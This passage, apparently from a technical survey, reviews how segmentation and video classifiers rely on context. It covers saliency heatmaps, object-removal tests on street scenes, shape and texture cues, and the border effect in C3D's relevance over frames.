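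This makes context heatmaps harder to use. Removing the surroundings corrected the label of the cow mistaken for a horse, but it would not be enough for some of the birds. A developer could see the water marked on the heatmap, remove it, and still get the wrong label for the bird.

In the masking tests on the bird data, networks still located the painted-over birds well, with an overlap of about 0.80 or more. They may simply have traced the painted area, since a flat patch in the shape of a bird is easy to spot. This casts some doubt on Achara and colleagues' conclusion that the background alone is enough to locate the bird.

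### A warning score that needs no labels

Counting flips requires the true labels, which a car on the road doesn't have. Achara and colleagues therefore propose a risk score that uses only the network's own probabilities. For each pixel, take the probabilities p₁ and p₂ of the two object classes and ignore the background. With q = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂), the pixel's risk is the entropy

r = −q · ln q − (1 − q) · ln(1 − q).

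The value of r is zero when the network is certain which object class applies and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the two classes are equally likely. For the pixel on the cyclist's jacket, with probabilities of 0.70 for "rider" and 0.25 for "person", r is 0.58. If the probabilities were 0.94 and 0.01, r would be 0.06. The score for an image is the average of r over all pixels that the network labels as an object.

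When Achara and colleagues sorted the test images by this score into ten equal groups, flips were close to zero in the low-risk groups and rose sharply in the highest. But with a 95% tie, flips also appeared in groups with lower scores. This is a serious weakness in an alarm for spurious cues, because the networks that relied most on the cue also made more of their mistakes with little uncertainty.

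The score also can't identify the cue. A developer could use it to choose which images to compute heatmaps for, since computing one for every object in every frame would be slow. In a street scene with 19 classes, someone would first have to choose which pairs of classes to compare. Achara and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they studied only two object classes and two kinds of scene.

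### Planted cues on driving data

For a newer test, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues rendered six synthetic datasets with 82 kinds of German traffic sign (*Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, 2025). In three of them, each sign appears in the setting where the traffic code makes it most likely, so deer warnings have natural backgrounds and warnings about children have urban ones. In the other three, the backgrounds are random. The task is to classify the one sign in each image, so the results are only indirect evidence about segmentation.

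Sielemann and colleagues measured how much of each map's positive importance fell on the sign, using Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM. Kernel SHAP estimates the contribution of each square of the image by hiding many different combinations of squares. For ConvNeXt-Small, a modern convolutional network, with all signs seen from the front, the Kernel SHAP share on the sign was 0.659 after training with random backgrounds and 0.633 after training with matching ones. This drop is in the expected direction but tiny. For the same two networks, the Grad-CAM share rose from 0.547 to 0.587. A developer relying on Grad-CAM would have concluded that the planted cue had made the network rely more on the sign.

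The small shift in Kernel SHAP may still be right. The network trained on matching backgrounds classified 99.89% of signs correctly when the test backgrounds matched and 99.80% when they were random, so it barely depended on them. With faint cues, a map that hardly changes could mean either that the method is insensitive or that the network hardly uses the cue.

Another result gives more reason to doubt that importance outside the object is a symptom of reliance on a spurious cue. Sielemann and colleagues also trained networks on signs of a single shape, such as triangles only. For ConvNeXt-Small, this raised the share of importance on the sign by 0.030 to 0.074, while the planted backgrounds changed it by 0.005 to 0.026. Their explanation is that a network that has to tell triangles from circles looks at the edge of the sign against its background. On this measure, that legitimate reason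 for looking at the background had a larger effect than the planted cue.

Scene cues can reduce accuracy far more than they did for the signs. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained classifiers on synthetic images of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks. Each type appeared in only two of four settings, and the test images swapped the settings. After standard training, accuracy was 37.9% overall and 9.5% for the worst combination of vehicle and setting, although the worst-case figure varied widely between runs. Cutting the vehicles out and pasting them onto other backgrounds during training raised worst-case accuracy to 87.2%. Group DRO, which needs some training images of vehicles outside their usual settings, reached only 4.8%.

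The difference probably comes from how much the background reveals about the class. Knowing that a sign stands in a town still leaves dozens of candidates, and designers make signs easy to tell apart. In the vehicle data, the setting narrows four types down to two, and no training image breaks this pattern. Roder and Schweighofer did not test heatmaps on these images. Doing so would have been useful, because a collapse this large leaves no doubt that the networks relied on the setting.

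Real streets also contain many cues at once. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, planted two cues in a set of car images. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car 95% of the time, and both were mismatched in only 0.25% of the training images. They found that many methods for reducing reliance on one cue made the networks rely more on another. As with the invented rider, grid saliency might mark only one of the two cues, and a developer who then trained the network to ignore that cue could make it rely more on the unmarked one.

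The planted ties are also much tidier than natural ones. The birds and cars have 95% ties, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses 98% in two of its image tests, and the tied digit in Hoyer and colleagues' benchmark never appears without its texture. The builders also know that each planted cue is irrelevant, whereas driving cues are often partly useful. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) describes driving networks that had learned to steer towards nearby points on the planned route, which helped them get back on course after an error but also made them cut corners when turning.

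The baseline is the hardest part of the digit test to reproduce for street scenes. Nine digits had no planted cue, so their maps provided a clean comparison for the digit that was tied to one. Cityscapes has no clean classes, because cars, poles and pedestrians all have their usual surroundings, and a rider is by definition riding something. A high detection score for "rider" would be correct, but it would not be evidence of a fault.

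A more practical approach is to find a suspected cue first and then plant it as a test. Li and colleagues noticed that heatmaps for the class "carton" in ImageNet, a large photo collection, marked a watermark common in that class's training images. They then laid a similar watermark over every test image. This confirmed their suspicion, as a ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points while its accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

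## What do segmentation networks rely on in real street scenes?

A single heatmap of an ordinary street proves little, so Hoyer and colleagues added up the maps for a whole dataset to find which kinds of context recurred.

### Heatmaps summed over Cityscapes

They used the 500 validation images of Cityscapes and DeepLabv3+, a widely used convolutional segmentation network, with a small encoder. For each image and class, they computed the context version of grid saliency for all objects of at least 10,000 pixels. They then looked up the true class of every marked pixel, added up the mask values for each class, and divided by the total to get each context class's share of the importance. A share of 22% for bicycles means that 22% of the total mask value lay on bicycles.

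The shares need a baseline because a car nearly always has road under it. Hoyer and colleagues drew a band around the same objects, covering 400,000 pixels per image, or about a fifth of the picture, and measured each class's share of it. A map that marked nearby pixels indiscriminately would give roughly the same shares as the band.

Compared with the baseline, importance in the real maps for riders shifted away from road, vegetation and buildings, mainly towards bicycles. For cars, it shifted away from buildings and vegetation, and most of it lay on road, sidewalk and other cars. Some car maps also highlighted signs painted on the road. For bicycles, importance was higher on sidewalk than on road. This comes closest to a spurious cue, since a network should also recognise a bicycle lying in the middle of the road.

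The shares come from uneven numbers of images, with 249 for cars but only 45 for persons, 39 for riders and 16 for motorcycles. Hoyer and colleagues left out every image with an empty map and every image where the search failed to restore 90% of the original score. The shares therefore show where the useful context was when the network needed it, but not how often the network needed it.

### When the label is wrong

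For mislabelled objects, the request region in the same count was only the part of an object that had received a particular wrong label, and the minimum size fell to 625 pixels. The table compares some of the shares with those for correctly labelled objects.

| True class | Network's label | Images | Road | Bicycle | Building | Car | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 160 | 17% | 22% | 11% | 7% | 2% |
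| Rider | Person | 67 | 13% | 10% | 24% | 5% | 11% |
| Person | Person | 217 | 12% | 3% | 22% | 9% | 5% |
| Person | Rider | 45 | 9% | 18% | 13% | 4% | 15% |
| Car | Car | 323 | 39% | 2% | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Car | Person | 33 | 14% | 1% | 14% | 28% | 22% |

When the network mistakes a rider for a person, the bicycle share drops from 22% to 10% and the building share rises from 11% to 24%. When it mistakes a person for a rider, the bicycle share rises from 3% to 18%. In both cases, the shares move towards those for objects that really belong to the predicted class. This is expected because the search selects context that supports whatever label the network gave.

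We can't conclude from these numbers that buildings mislead the network into predicting "person", because Hoyer and colleagues report no nearby-pixel baseline for the errors. The mislabelled riders may simply have had more building and less bicycle around them. For example, a rider whose bicycle is hidden behind a parked car is harder to label, and there is also less bicycle for the map to mark. The choice of region may also contribute. In the earlier example, the network correctly labelled a rider's legs but not her upper body, which is further from the bicycle.

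The low size limit also makes the mask's coarseness a bigger problem, because the smallest request regions would fill less than a sixth of one cell. When the network labels a pole "building", 57% of the importance lies on buildings, and when it labels a pole "vegetation", 63% lies on vegetation. Some of this may be genuine reliance on context, but a pole is so thin that any cell next to it consists mostly of whatever is behind the pole.

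Maps of single errors can be more informative than the totals. In one image, the network labelled a pedestrian's arms, head and shoulders "rider" and the rest of the body "person". The map for the "rider" part marked the pedestrian's arms and the handles of the stroller they were pushing, while the map for the "person" part did not. Hoyer and colleagues suggest that the pose of the arms caused the error, perhaps together with the stroller handles' resemblance to bicycle handles. This explanation could be tested, for instance on photographs of people pushing shopping carts.

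### Sky, road markings and 25 bands of light

Vinogradova and colleagues provide weaker evidence for driving scenes, since they showed only two Seg-Grad-CAM maps for Cityscapes and ran no quantitative test. The map for a single pixel of flat ground mostly highlighted similar ground. The sky map mentioned earlier highlighted a tree, and they suggest that trees may help the network find the sky. That is plausible, since the sky often begins where a treetop ends. However, the method's averaging discards location, which could also explain why the tree is bright.

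In *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025) trained U-Nets on driving scenes from a hyperspectral camera, which records 25 narrow bands of mostly near-infrared light, to find out what the extra bands contributed. Seg-Grad-CAM marked nearly the whole image as important for road markings. Without its averaging step, the map looked more sensible, but they didn't consider it reliable either, because its values aren't guaranteed to add up to the network's score. They argue that maps without this property can't be meaningfully compared across networks.

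They examined the last layer instead, where each class's score at a pixel is a weighted sum of 32 numbers, one from each feature map. This makes it possible to see which feature maps raised or lowered the score. They visually compared selected feature maps across networks trained on one, three and 25 bands. In the one-band network, and to a lesser extent in the three-band network, a feature map that supports "road" also responded to some vegetation.

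The 25-band network had a higher IoU than the one-band network on vegetation (94.1% against 89.3%) and on the mixed class "other", which includes sidewalks (80.9% against 70.3%). It did slightly worse on road markings (89.3% against 91.0%). Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues trace this to a preprocessing step that divides each band by the sum of all 25. The division removes overall brightness, so sunlit and shaded leaves look alike to the network, but it also blurs edges that are mainly differences in brightness, such as those of painted lines.

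Only the 25-band network used this step, so the networks compared differ in both the number of bands and the treatment of brightness. The weighted sum is exact, but it covers only the final layer. It doesn't show which parts of the photograph produced the 32 numbers, so it can't reveal whether a network relies on context.

### Which feature mattered, as well as where

A segmentation heatmap often just resembles the object's outline, as Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) note in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. Their method, L-CRP, uses relevance propagation to compute a separate heatmap for each feature inside the network:

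1. Give a relevance of 1 to every output pixel in the request region that has the chosen label, and 0 to all others.
2. Send the relevance back layer by layer. If neuron i contributed z_ij to the total input z_j of neuron j, it receives the fraction z_ij / z_j of neuron j's relevance.
3. At one layer, keep only the relevance that passes through a single channel, and continue to the input.

Each channel counts as one "concept". Researchers infer what a channel responds to from the images in which it was most relevant. In one photograph of a horse, a channel for vertical bars contributed to the label "horse", and its heatmap highlighted a hurdle.

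A context score then measures how much a concept relies on the background. It is the share of the concept's positive relevance that falls outside the object's true outline, averaged over many images. If a concept has 10 units of positive relevance in an image and 7 lie outside the object, its score for that image is 0.7.

Dreyer and colleagues checked the context score by replacing the background with grey, noise or random colours, or blending it with them, and measuring how much the relevance of each concept changed. The relevance of a concept that draws on the background should change a lot. For a U-Net trained on Cityscapes, the context score had a correlation of 0.55 with this change, compared with 0.50 for a simpler score based on where the channel was active. In street scenes, a high context score is therefore only a moderate indication that the background matters. The context score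 had a clearer advantage in average error across four networks, at 0.17 compared with 0.40 for the simpler score. The simpler score overestimates context because a channel can be active on objects that had nothing to do with the prediction. For example, a channel for giraffe skin is active on every giraffe in the picture, even if only one of them affected the prediction.

The paper's clearest examples of bias come from a detector, which draws boxes around objects in everyday photographs. In one image, concepts for dogs contributed to its detection of a frisbee, and the detector missed the frisbee when the dog was edited out. Switching off the dog concepts lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in images with a dog and had no significant effect in images without one.

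The detector also relied more on people to find surfboards than on surfboards to find people. In the training data, 97% of the images with a surfboard also show a person, but only 5% of the images with a person show a surfboard.

The extra detail takes work to interpret, because accounting for 80% of the relevance in the Cityscapes network requires studying between 22% and 27% of the concepts, depending on the propagation rule. The meaning of a concept can also change with the class. One channel responded to the waves around boats, the blankets on beds and the feathers of birds, so each class needs its own context scores.

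### Taking the cars out of the picture

Erasing the dog tested the dependence directly. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) had already done this systematically for segmentation in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*. They tested UPerNet, a convolutional network, on ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes. They erased one class of object at a time from each image, using its true outline, and had a second network fill the hole with plausible background. They then compared the segmentation of the rest of the image before and after the erasure.

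For a class c and a removed class d, their measure is

AR(c, d) is the fraction of images containing both c and d in which removing d changes the IoU of c by at least α.

An AR of 21% for road and car means that removing the cars noticeably changed the segmentation of the road in 21% of the images that show both. Whether a change counts as noticeable depends on α, whose value the paper does not give. AR includes both improvements and declines. Most changes made the segmentation worse, but removing armchairs, for instance, improved the segmentation of chairs and sofas.

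For most pairs of classes, removing one had little effect on the segmentation of the other. Some effects were harmless. Removing a plant changed the segmentation of its pot in 50% of cases, often because the network then labelled the pot "trash can", which an empty pot resembles. Shetty and colleagues were more worried about the effect of removing cars, which changed the segmentation of road in 21% of cases and of sidewalk in 22%. In one example, the network labelled part of the road "sidewalk" once the car was gone, although the scene had no sidewalk.

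Traces of editing in the filled hole might have caused some of these changes. To check this, Shetty and colleagues flipped the outline of the removed object horizontally and erased and refilled that area instead, leaving the object in place. The segmentation hardly changed. They also argue that if editing traces were the cause, every removal would have disturbed the network, but only a few did.

These are good arguments, but they don't quite settle the question for cars. Removing a car usually leaves a patch of invented asphalt in or beside the road, where traces of editing are most likely to affect the label "road". Removing a lamp or a pillow doesn't test this. The flipped patches would be a fairer comparison, but the paper shows them for only a few images. We would need to know how often a flipped patch changed the "road" label to compare it with the 21%.

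### Photographs that never had cars

Unedited photographs avoid this problem. Shetty and colleagues split 407 validation images into 258 with cars and 149 without, and measured the IoU of road and sidewalk in each group. They did the same for a network also trained on edited images.

| Training | Road, with cars | Road, without cars | Sidewalk, with cars | Sidewalk, without cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
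| Original images | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Edited images added | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Missing cars may not be the main reason for the large gaps in the first row. ADE20K is not a driving dataset, and its roads without cars may include country lanes, park paths and distant strips of asphalt. These would be harder to segment even for a network that ignored cars. The same number of wrong pixels also lowers the IoU more when the road area is small.

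The second row gives some idea of how much the cars matter. When the training set included edited images, removals affected the segmentation of road in 9% of cases instead of 21%, and of sidewalk in 14% instead of 22%. But the gap in road IoU between images with and without cars narrowed only from 0.18 to 0.14. If the network's dependence on cars had caused most of that gap, it would probably have narrowed more. The two measures are on different scales, so this is weak evidence at best.

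In a smaller experiment, Shetty and colleagues kept the test images fixed and varied the training images. The networks labeled only car, road and sidewalk, and were tested on images containing just one of the three. A network trained on all images scored 0.67, while one trained only on images with at least two of the classes scored 0.52. Part of that drop comes from having a third fewer training images, because the score also fell on test images with several classes, from 0.80 to 0.71. The rest is probably because the network never trained on a road, sidewalk or car by itself. Adding edited images to the training set raised the single-class score from 0.52 to 0.65.

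Erasing a random object from each training image lowered the mIoU on ADE20K from 0.377 to 0.320, because the object was often something large, like a bed or a mountain, and the second network couldn't fill the hole convincingly. The best version of the remedy mostly removed classes that the segmentation network already found easy, and penalised it for still labelling the hole with the removed class. This raised the mIoU slightly, to 0.385 on ADE20K and from 0.284 to 0.293 on a different dataset, Pascal Context.

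The three-class experiment suggests caution about such gains. Adding edited images to the full training set lowered the overall score from 0.774 to 0.742, while adding them to the smaller set raised it to 0.82, higher than any score with the full set. Shetty and colleagues call a related result surprising. A likely explanation is that scores vary a good deal between training runs. If so, a difference of 0.008 in mIoU means little.

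### Cars explained by road, and road by cars

In the Cityscapes heatmaps, road accounts for 39% of the importance when the network labels a car correctly. In the removal study, taking away cars changes the label of the road. The first result concerns how car labels depend on the road, and the second concerns how road labels depend on cars. The surfboard results show that such a dependence can be much stronger in one direction than in the other.

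Hoyer and colleagues did not use road or sidewalk as request classes, so their maps can't show whether the network needs cars to recognise a road. Shetty and colleagues did not test whether the network needs roads to recognise other classes, because filling in such a large area would have meant inventing most of the picture. The studies also used different networks and datasets. The two methods could disagree even on the same network, since grid saliency looks for context that is sufficient for a label and removal tests whether an object is necessary.

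A network trained on Cityscapes may depend less on cars to find the road than one trained on ADE20K. In Cityscapes, position in the frame alone is enough for an IoU of 80% on road. Position helps less in ADE20K, where photographs come from many viewpoints. The removal result could therefore overstate the danger for a driving system, although position won't help much at an unusual junction or in telling a road from the sidewalk beside it.

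One could settle the question by erasing cars from Cityscapes images and computing grid saliency for the road in the same scenes. The two methods would support each other if the saliency maps for the road highlighted cars and the network labeled the road differently once the cars were erased.

### Shape, texture and colour

A network can also rely on the wrong properties of the object itself. It might recognise a road by the grain of the asphalt and fail on cobblestones. In *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024) investigated how much a network can learn from shape, texture or colour alone by training new networks on each of several altered versions of Cityscapes.

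To remove texture, they smoothed the colours within each outline without blending them across its edges. To remove shape, they cut out pieces of each class, stitched them into mosaics, and filled randomly placed cells with the mosaics. They also reduced images to contour lines. To test colour, they used a network that receives one pixel at a time. The table gives the mIoU on Cityscapes for a convolutional network and for SegFormer, a transformer. All networks were tested on the original photographs, which were converted to greyscale for networks trained on grey images.

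| Training images | Convolutional network | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.2% | 66.4% |
| Greyscale | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| Shape and colour, no texture | 42.2% | 50.5% |
| Texture and colour, no shape | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Contour lines only | 13.4% | 11.3% |
| Colour of single pixels | 11.3% | not reported |

Colour contributes little when shape and texture are both available, since using greyscale images lowered performance by only one or two points. Networks given shape and colour did much better than those given texture and colour. The texture network was mainly useful for classes that cover large areas, such as road, vegetation and buildings, and it was poor at the borders between classes. Within four pixels of a border, it labelled 37% of pixels correctly, compared with 56% for the shape network.

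Part of the advantage of shape may come from context. The smoothed images still show a street with cars on the road and sky at the top. In the texture images, a cell of sky can lie next to a cell of car, so the network learns nothing about where things belong. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of an object's shape from the effect of the layout around it.

The low score for contour lines is also misleading, because the network was trained on line drawings but tested on photographs. When Mütze and colleagues converted the test images to contours as well, the convolutional network reached 55.8%, more than the 48.5% that the shape-and-colour network reached on smoothed test images. So outlines and layout are enough for much of the task.

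In the driving simulator CARLA, by contrast, the convolutional network trained on texture and colour reached 56.5% and was more accurate than the shape network inside objects. Mütze and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's small number of textures, which makes each one a strong clue to the class. A network trained in simulation could therefore learn to rely on textures that are far less distinctive on a real street.

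What a network can learn from texture is not necessarily what it uses when it has everything. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, tested networks that had trained on ordinary images. They gave 23 segmentation networks smoothed images, and also images whose contents they had shuffled into 32 irregular cells. If Q_S is a network's mIoU on the smoothed images, Q_T its mIoU on the shuffled ones, and s and t the averages of these scores over all the networks compared, then

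shape bias = (Q_S / s) / (Q_S / s + Q_T / t).

Suppose the average network scores 40% on smoothed images and 20% on shuffled ones. A network that scores 44% and 18% then has a shape bias of 1.1 / (1.1 + 0.9) = 0.55. Heinert and colleagues interpret values above 0.5 as a preference for shape. But because each score is divided by the average, 0.55 only means that the network favors shape more than the average network in the comparison. Even if all 23 networks depended heavily on texture, about half could still score above 0.5.

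Performance on the texture images was less useful in segmentation than in image classification for predicting how well a network performs on corrupted images, such as noisy ones.

### Transformers and pre-trained models

Most of the evidence on context comes from convolutional networks published by 2018, and segmenters have changed since. *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (2025) describes one that is little more than a plain transformer. It starts from DINOv2, a large model pre-trained on unlabelled images. Given a starting point like this, most of the specialised parts of earlier segmenters can be removed with minimal loss of accuracy.

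It is hard to predict whether such models depend more or less on context. A stronger network may rely on it less. When Hoyer and colleagues compared two encoders on everyday photographs, the smaller one used the rails to label a train and the more powerful one did not. In the cue experiments by Mütze and colleagues, SegFormer learned more than the convolutional network from most of the altered datasets, but the ranking of the cues was almost the same for both.

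A transformer, on the other hand, mixes information from the whole image into every tile. *REBASE* (2026) describes how this causes errors when DINOv2 is used to find an object in a new image from one outlined example. Because each tile's features also carry information about the surrounding scene, parts of the new image can match the example just because the two scenes are alike. These matches then become misleading hints for SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model. The paper proposes estimating the main directions of variation among the example's background tiles and removing them from all the features.

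*Annotation-Free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation for Remote-Sensing Images* (2025) reports a similar problem in models trained to match whole images with text. The overall theme of an image can activate regions unrelated to the class in question. Subtracting a scaled global component from each tile's features reduces this effect. The paper uses aerial and satellite images, so the size of the effect in street scenes is unknown.

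Context also helps these models. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) had GPT-4o, a general model for text and images, segment photographs by naming the class of one region at a time. The model received crops of each region at several scales, and leaving out the crop that showed the surroundings lowered the mIoU by more than 10 points.

None of these works repeats the Cityscapes heatmap statistics or the car-removal experiment on a newer segmenter, though both methods can be applied to transformers.

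## Which frames does a classifier trained on short video snippets rely on?

A heatmap of a video shows both where and when a network found its evidence, because the scores of all the pixels in a frame can be added up to give a score for that frame. Anders and colleagues did this in 2018 for the sports classifier C3D and found that it relied more on the first and last frames of a snippet than on those in between, which they called the border effect. *Understanding Patch-Based Learning of Video Data by Explaining Predictions*, a 2019 book chapter by Anders, Montavon and colleagues, describes the same effect.

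Srinivasan, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable human action recognition in compressed domain*, had already applied relevance propagation to video, using a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) rather than a neural network. Their method only partly decoded the compressed video files, which saves a lot of computation. It summarized each video as a long list of statistics, called a Fisher vector, which the support vector machine used to choose the action. They traced each decision back through all of these steps to the input. In many videos from HMDB51, a dataset of human actions, a few frames contributed most of the evidence.

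### From the class score back to the pixels

Anders and colleagues used deep Taylor decomposition, a version of relevance propagation. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, built it around two requirements. Relevance must be conserved, so that it adds up to the class score, and no pixel may have negative relevance. If f(x) is the class score and R_p,t the relevance of pixel p in frame t, then

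f(x) = Σ R_p,t, with every R_p,t ≥ 0.

A heatmap can meet both of these requirements without being faithful. Montavon and colleagues point out that spreading the score evenly over the image meets them, and so does giving the entire score to the first pixel. The explanation therefore depends on the rule that divides the score.

The rule comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a linear formula near a chosen point. Here the chosen point is an input x̃ that resembles x but has a class score of zero. For the class "building", it might be the same photograph with the building blurred out. The relevance of a pixel is the gradient at x̃ times the difference between the two versions of the pixel:

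R_p = (∂f/∂x_p at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p).

Finding a good expansion point x̃ for a whole network is slow and sometimes fails. Deep Taylor decomposition instead makes a separate Taylor expansion for each neuron, for which a suitable point is easy to find. These expansions lead to fixed rules for passing relevance down from layer to layer, so they don't have to be carried out one by one.

In the hidden layers, a neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their positive contributions. Let a_i be the activation of neuron i, and let w_ij⁺ be the weight of its connection to neuron j, with negative weights set to zero. Neuron i then receives from neuron j

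R_i←j = R_j · a_i w_ij⁺ / Σ_k a_k w_kj⁺,

where the sum runs over all the neurons that feed j.

Suppose three neurons contribute +1, +1 and −1.2 to neuron j, whose relevance equals its total input of 0.8. The positive rule gives the two positive contributors 0.4 each and the negative one nothing. The rule that Dreyer and colleagues used for street scenes assigns relevance in proportion to each contribution's share of the total, which would give 1.0, 1.0 and −1.2. Both results add up to 0.8, but the positive rule leaves out the evidence against the label.

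C3D also contains pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small block. Anders and colleagues divided each block's relevance among all its activations in proportion to their values, so a frame can receive relevance even if pooling discarded its activation.

Pixels need their own rule. Their values may be zero or negative after rescaling, and darkness can be evidence too. If l and h are the lowest and highest values that a pixel can have, its share is proportional to

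x_i w_ij − l · w_ij⁺ − h · w_ij⁻,

where w_ij⁻ is the weight if it is negative, and zero otherwise. For a positive weight w this equals w · (x − l), and for a negative weight it equals |w| · (h − x). A pixel's relevance thus depends on how far it is from the value that would have lowered the neuron's input most. A black pixel gets a large share if the neuron responds to darkness and nothing if it responds to brightness.

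For comparison, Anders and colleagues computed the squared gradient at each pixel. These values add up to the squared length of the gradient, not the class score. Montavon and colleagues had tried squared gradients on pairs of handwritten digits, and the method assigned considerable importance to the empty edges of the image.

### More relevance at both ends

Anders and colleagues computed explanations for C3D's predictions on 1,000 test videos from Sports-1M, using the usual 16-frame snippets. In a video of tumbling, the heatmap marked the athlete's hands, especially when they touched the trampoline, but not the trees in the background. Squared gradients gave a noisier map.

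To compare frames, they added up the relevance within each frame t to get R_t and divided by the total:

P_t = R_t / Σ R_t.

This is the frame's share of the relevance. If all 16 frames mattered equally, each would have a share of 0.0625. Anders and colleagues averaged the shares over the videos and fitted a parabola and a straight line to the averages:

q(t) = B · t² + C · t + D

l(t) = L · t + A

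A positive B means the ends of the snippet get more relevance than the middle, which is the border effect. A positive L means later frames get more relevance than earlier ones, which is the lookahead effect.

For the trained network, the parabola had B = 0.0010, C = −0.0168 and D = 0.1085. It is lowest at t = 0.0168 / 0.0020 = 8.4, close to the middle if the frames are numbered from 1 to 16. With that numbering, the first frame's share is 0.0010 − 0.0168 + 0.1085, or about 0.09. The same calculation gives the other shares in this table.

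| Network and method | Frame 1 | Frame 8 | Frame 16 | B | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, deep Taylor | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0.0007 |
| Trained, squared gradients | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.0018 | −0.0012 |
| Untrained, deep Taylor | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 | −0.0005 | −0.0002 |

Deep Taylor decomposition assigns each of the first and last frames about two and a half times as much relevance as a frame in the middle. The eight middle frames together get just over a third of the total, whereas an even spread would give them half. These figures are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded. They are also averages over many videos, so they don't show how many individual videos follow the pattern.

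Part of any such pattern could come from the architecture. C3D's filters span three frames and move one frame at a time, so they cover each inner frame in three positions but the first and last frames in only two. This gives the middle frames more connections to the output. In an untrained C3D with random weights, the middle frames also had more relevance, as the table shows. Training reversed this, so the layout of the connections alone can't explain the border effect.

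The border effect was even larger with squared gradients, so the rules of deep Taylor decomposition probably didn't cause it. But both methods analyse the same trained network, so their agreement doesn't explain why the network relies more on those frames.

Tran and colleagues, who built C3D, had earlier traced the activity of its inner feature maps back to the pixels and observed that the network picks up appearance in the first few frames and then follows the most noticeable motion. That fits a high share for the first frame but gives no reason to expect an equally high one for the last. The two results don't directly conflict, because Tran and colleagues examined individual feature maps rather than a class score.

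C3D's training snippets started at random points in the video, so a frame's position in the snippet revealed almost nothing about the sport. The border effect therefore isn't a spurious cue in the usual sense, but it does make how much a moment counts depend on where the video is cut. A decisive half-twist in frame 8 of one snippet would be at the end of another that starts eight frames earlier. Averaging the predictions over many snippets should even this out.

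### Wider steps between frames

Anders and colleagues interpret the border effect as an attempt by the network to look beyond its input, although it never receives the frames outside the snippet. Their idea is that 16 consecutive frames, about half a second of video, are often too few to recognise a sport, and that the frames at the ends are closest to the missing ones. If so, the effect should weaken when the snippet covers more of the video.

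They tested this by varying the step size, the number of video frames from one input frame to the next, without retraining the network. The smallest step was 1/16, which repeats a single frame 16 times. They doubled it repeatedly up to 32, which spreads the 16 input frames over 481 video frames, or about 16 seconds at 30 frames per second. The border effect was strong for small steps and weakened as the step grew. It was also clear in a demolition derby video with so little motion that each frame looks much like the next.

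The step size also affected accuracy. Anders and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the true sport was among the network's top five. C3D was correct for about 60% of videos at a step of 1, which it was trained with. A step of 2 raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and larger steps lowered it again until a step of 16. They conclude that their analysis led to a free improvement in accuracy.

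A gain of one percentage point is weak evidence. If the accuracy figures come from the same 1,000 videos, the net gain is ten videos, and the best of the ten step sizes was identified only after the results were known. The gain should be confirmed on other videos. It is also far smaller than what other changes can achieve. When Tran and colleagues averaged C3D's predictions over ten clips, its top five predictions included the true sport for 84.4% of videos.

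Wider coverage helps much more if the network is also trained with it. Fan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models*, compared two ways of choosing 16 frames from videos in Kinetics, a collection covering 400 human activities. I3D, another network with filters that extend over time, classified 72.5% of videos correctly when the frames were spread over the whole video, and 60.0% when they were consecutive frames from its centre. The comparison slightly understates how well consecutive frames work, because in practice people average the results from 10 to 30 such clips.

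The experiment by Anders and colleagues also shows that a weaker border effect doesn't imply a better classifier. At steps above 2, relevance became more even but accuracy fell. Accuracy probably fell because the network learned from videos at normal speed, and at a step of 8, everything appears to move eight times as fast.

### Later frames and opening titles

The lookahead effect is much smaller than the border effect. The fitted line rises by 0.01, from a share of 0.057 for the first frame to 0.067 for the last, while the parabola drops by more than 0.05 between the ends and the middle.

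Anders and colleagues suspected that the lookahead effect came from opening titles, which contain little information about the sport. To check, they moved the start of the snippet from the beginning of the video to frame 256 in steps of eight frames. The effect was large for the first three positions (offsets of 0, 8 and 16 frames) and then settled at a low level. In a dog-sledding video that began with an opening screen, the final frames had the most relevance, although the network still misclassified the snippet as "gridiron football".

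The result makes it likely that something at the start of many videos causes the effect. A fade-in from black would explain it better than a title screen, because the picture becomes clearer from frame to frame during a fade-in. At 30 frames per second, all three of those snippets end within about the first second, so a title shown for three seconds would fill each of them, and the later frames would be no more informative than the earlier ones. Looking through the videos with the largest lookahead effect would show which of the two is more common.

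In either case, the content of the frames seems to be the cause, rather than a fixed bias toward later positions. C3D was unlikely to learn such a bias because the snippets started at random points, so most frames of a long video were equally likely to appear anywhere in a snippet.

Under squared gradients, the lookahead effect changes sign (L = −0.0012), so earlier frames matter more. The two results need not contradict each other. A blank opening frame contributes nothing to the score for "tumbling", so it gets little relevance, but the score might change a great deal if something appeared in it. Any claim that C3D relies more on later frames should therefore name the method used. The border effect has the same sign under both methods.

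### Missing context or repeated frames?

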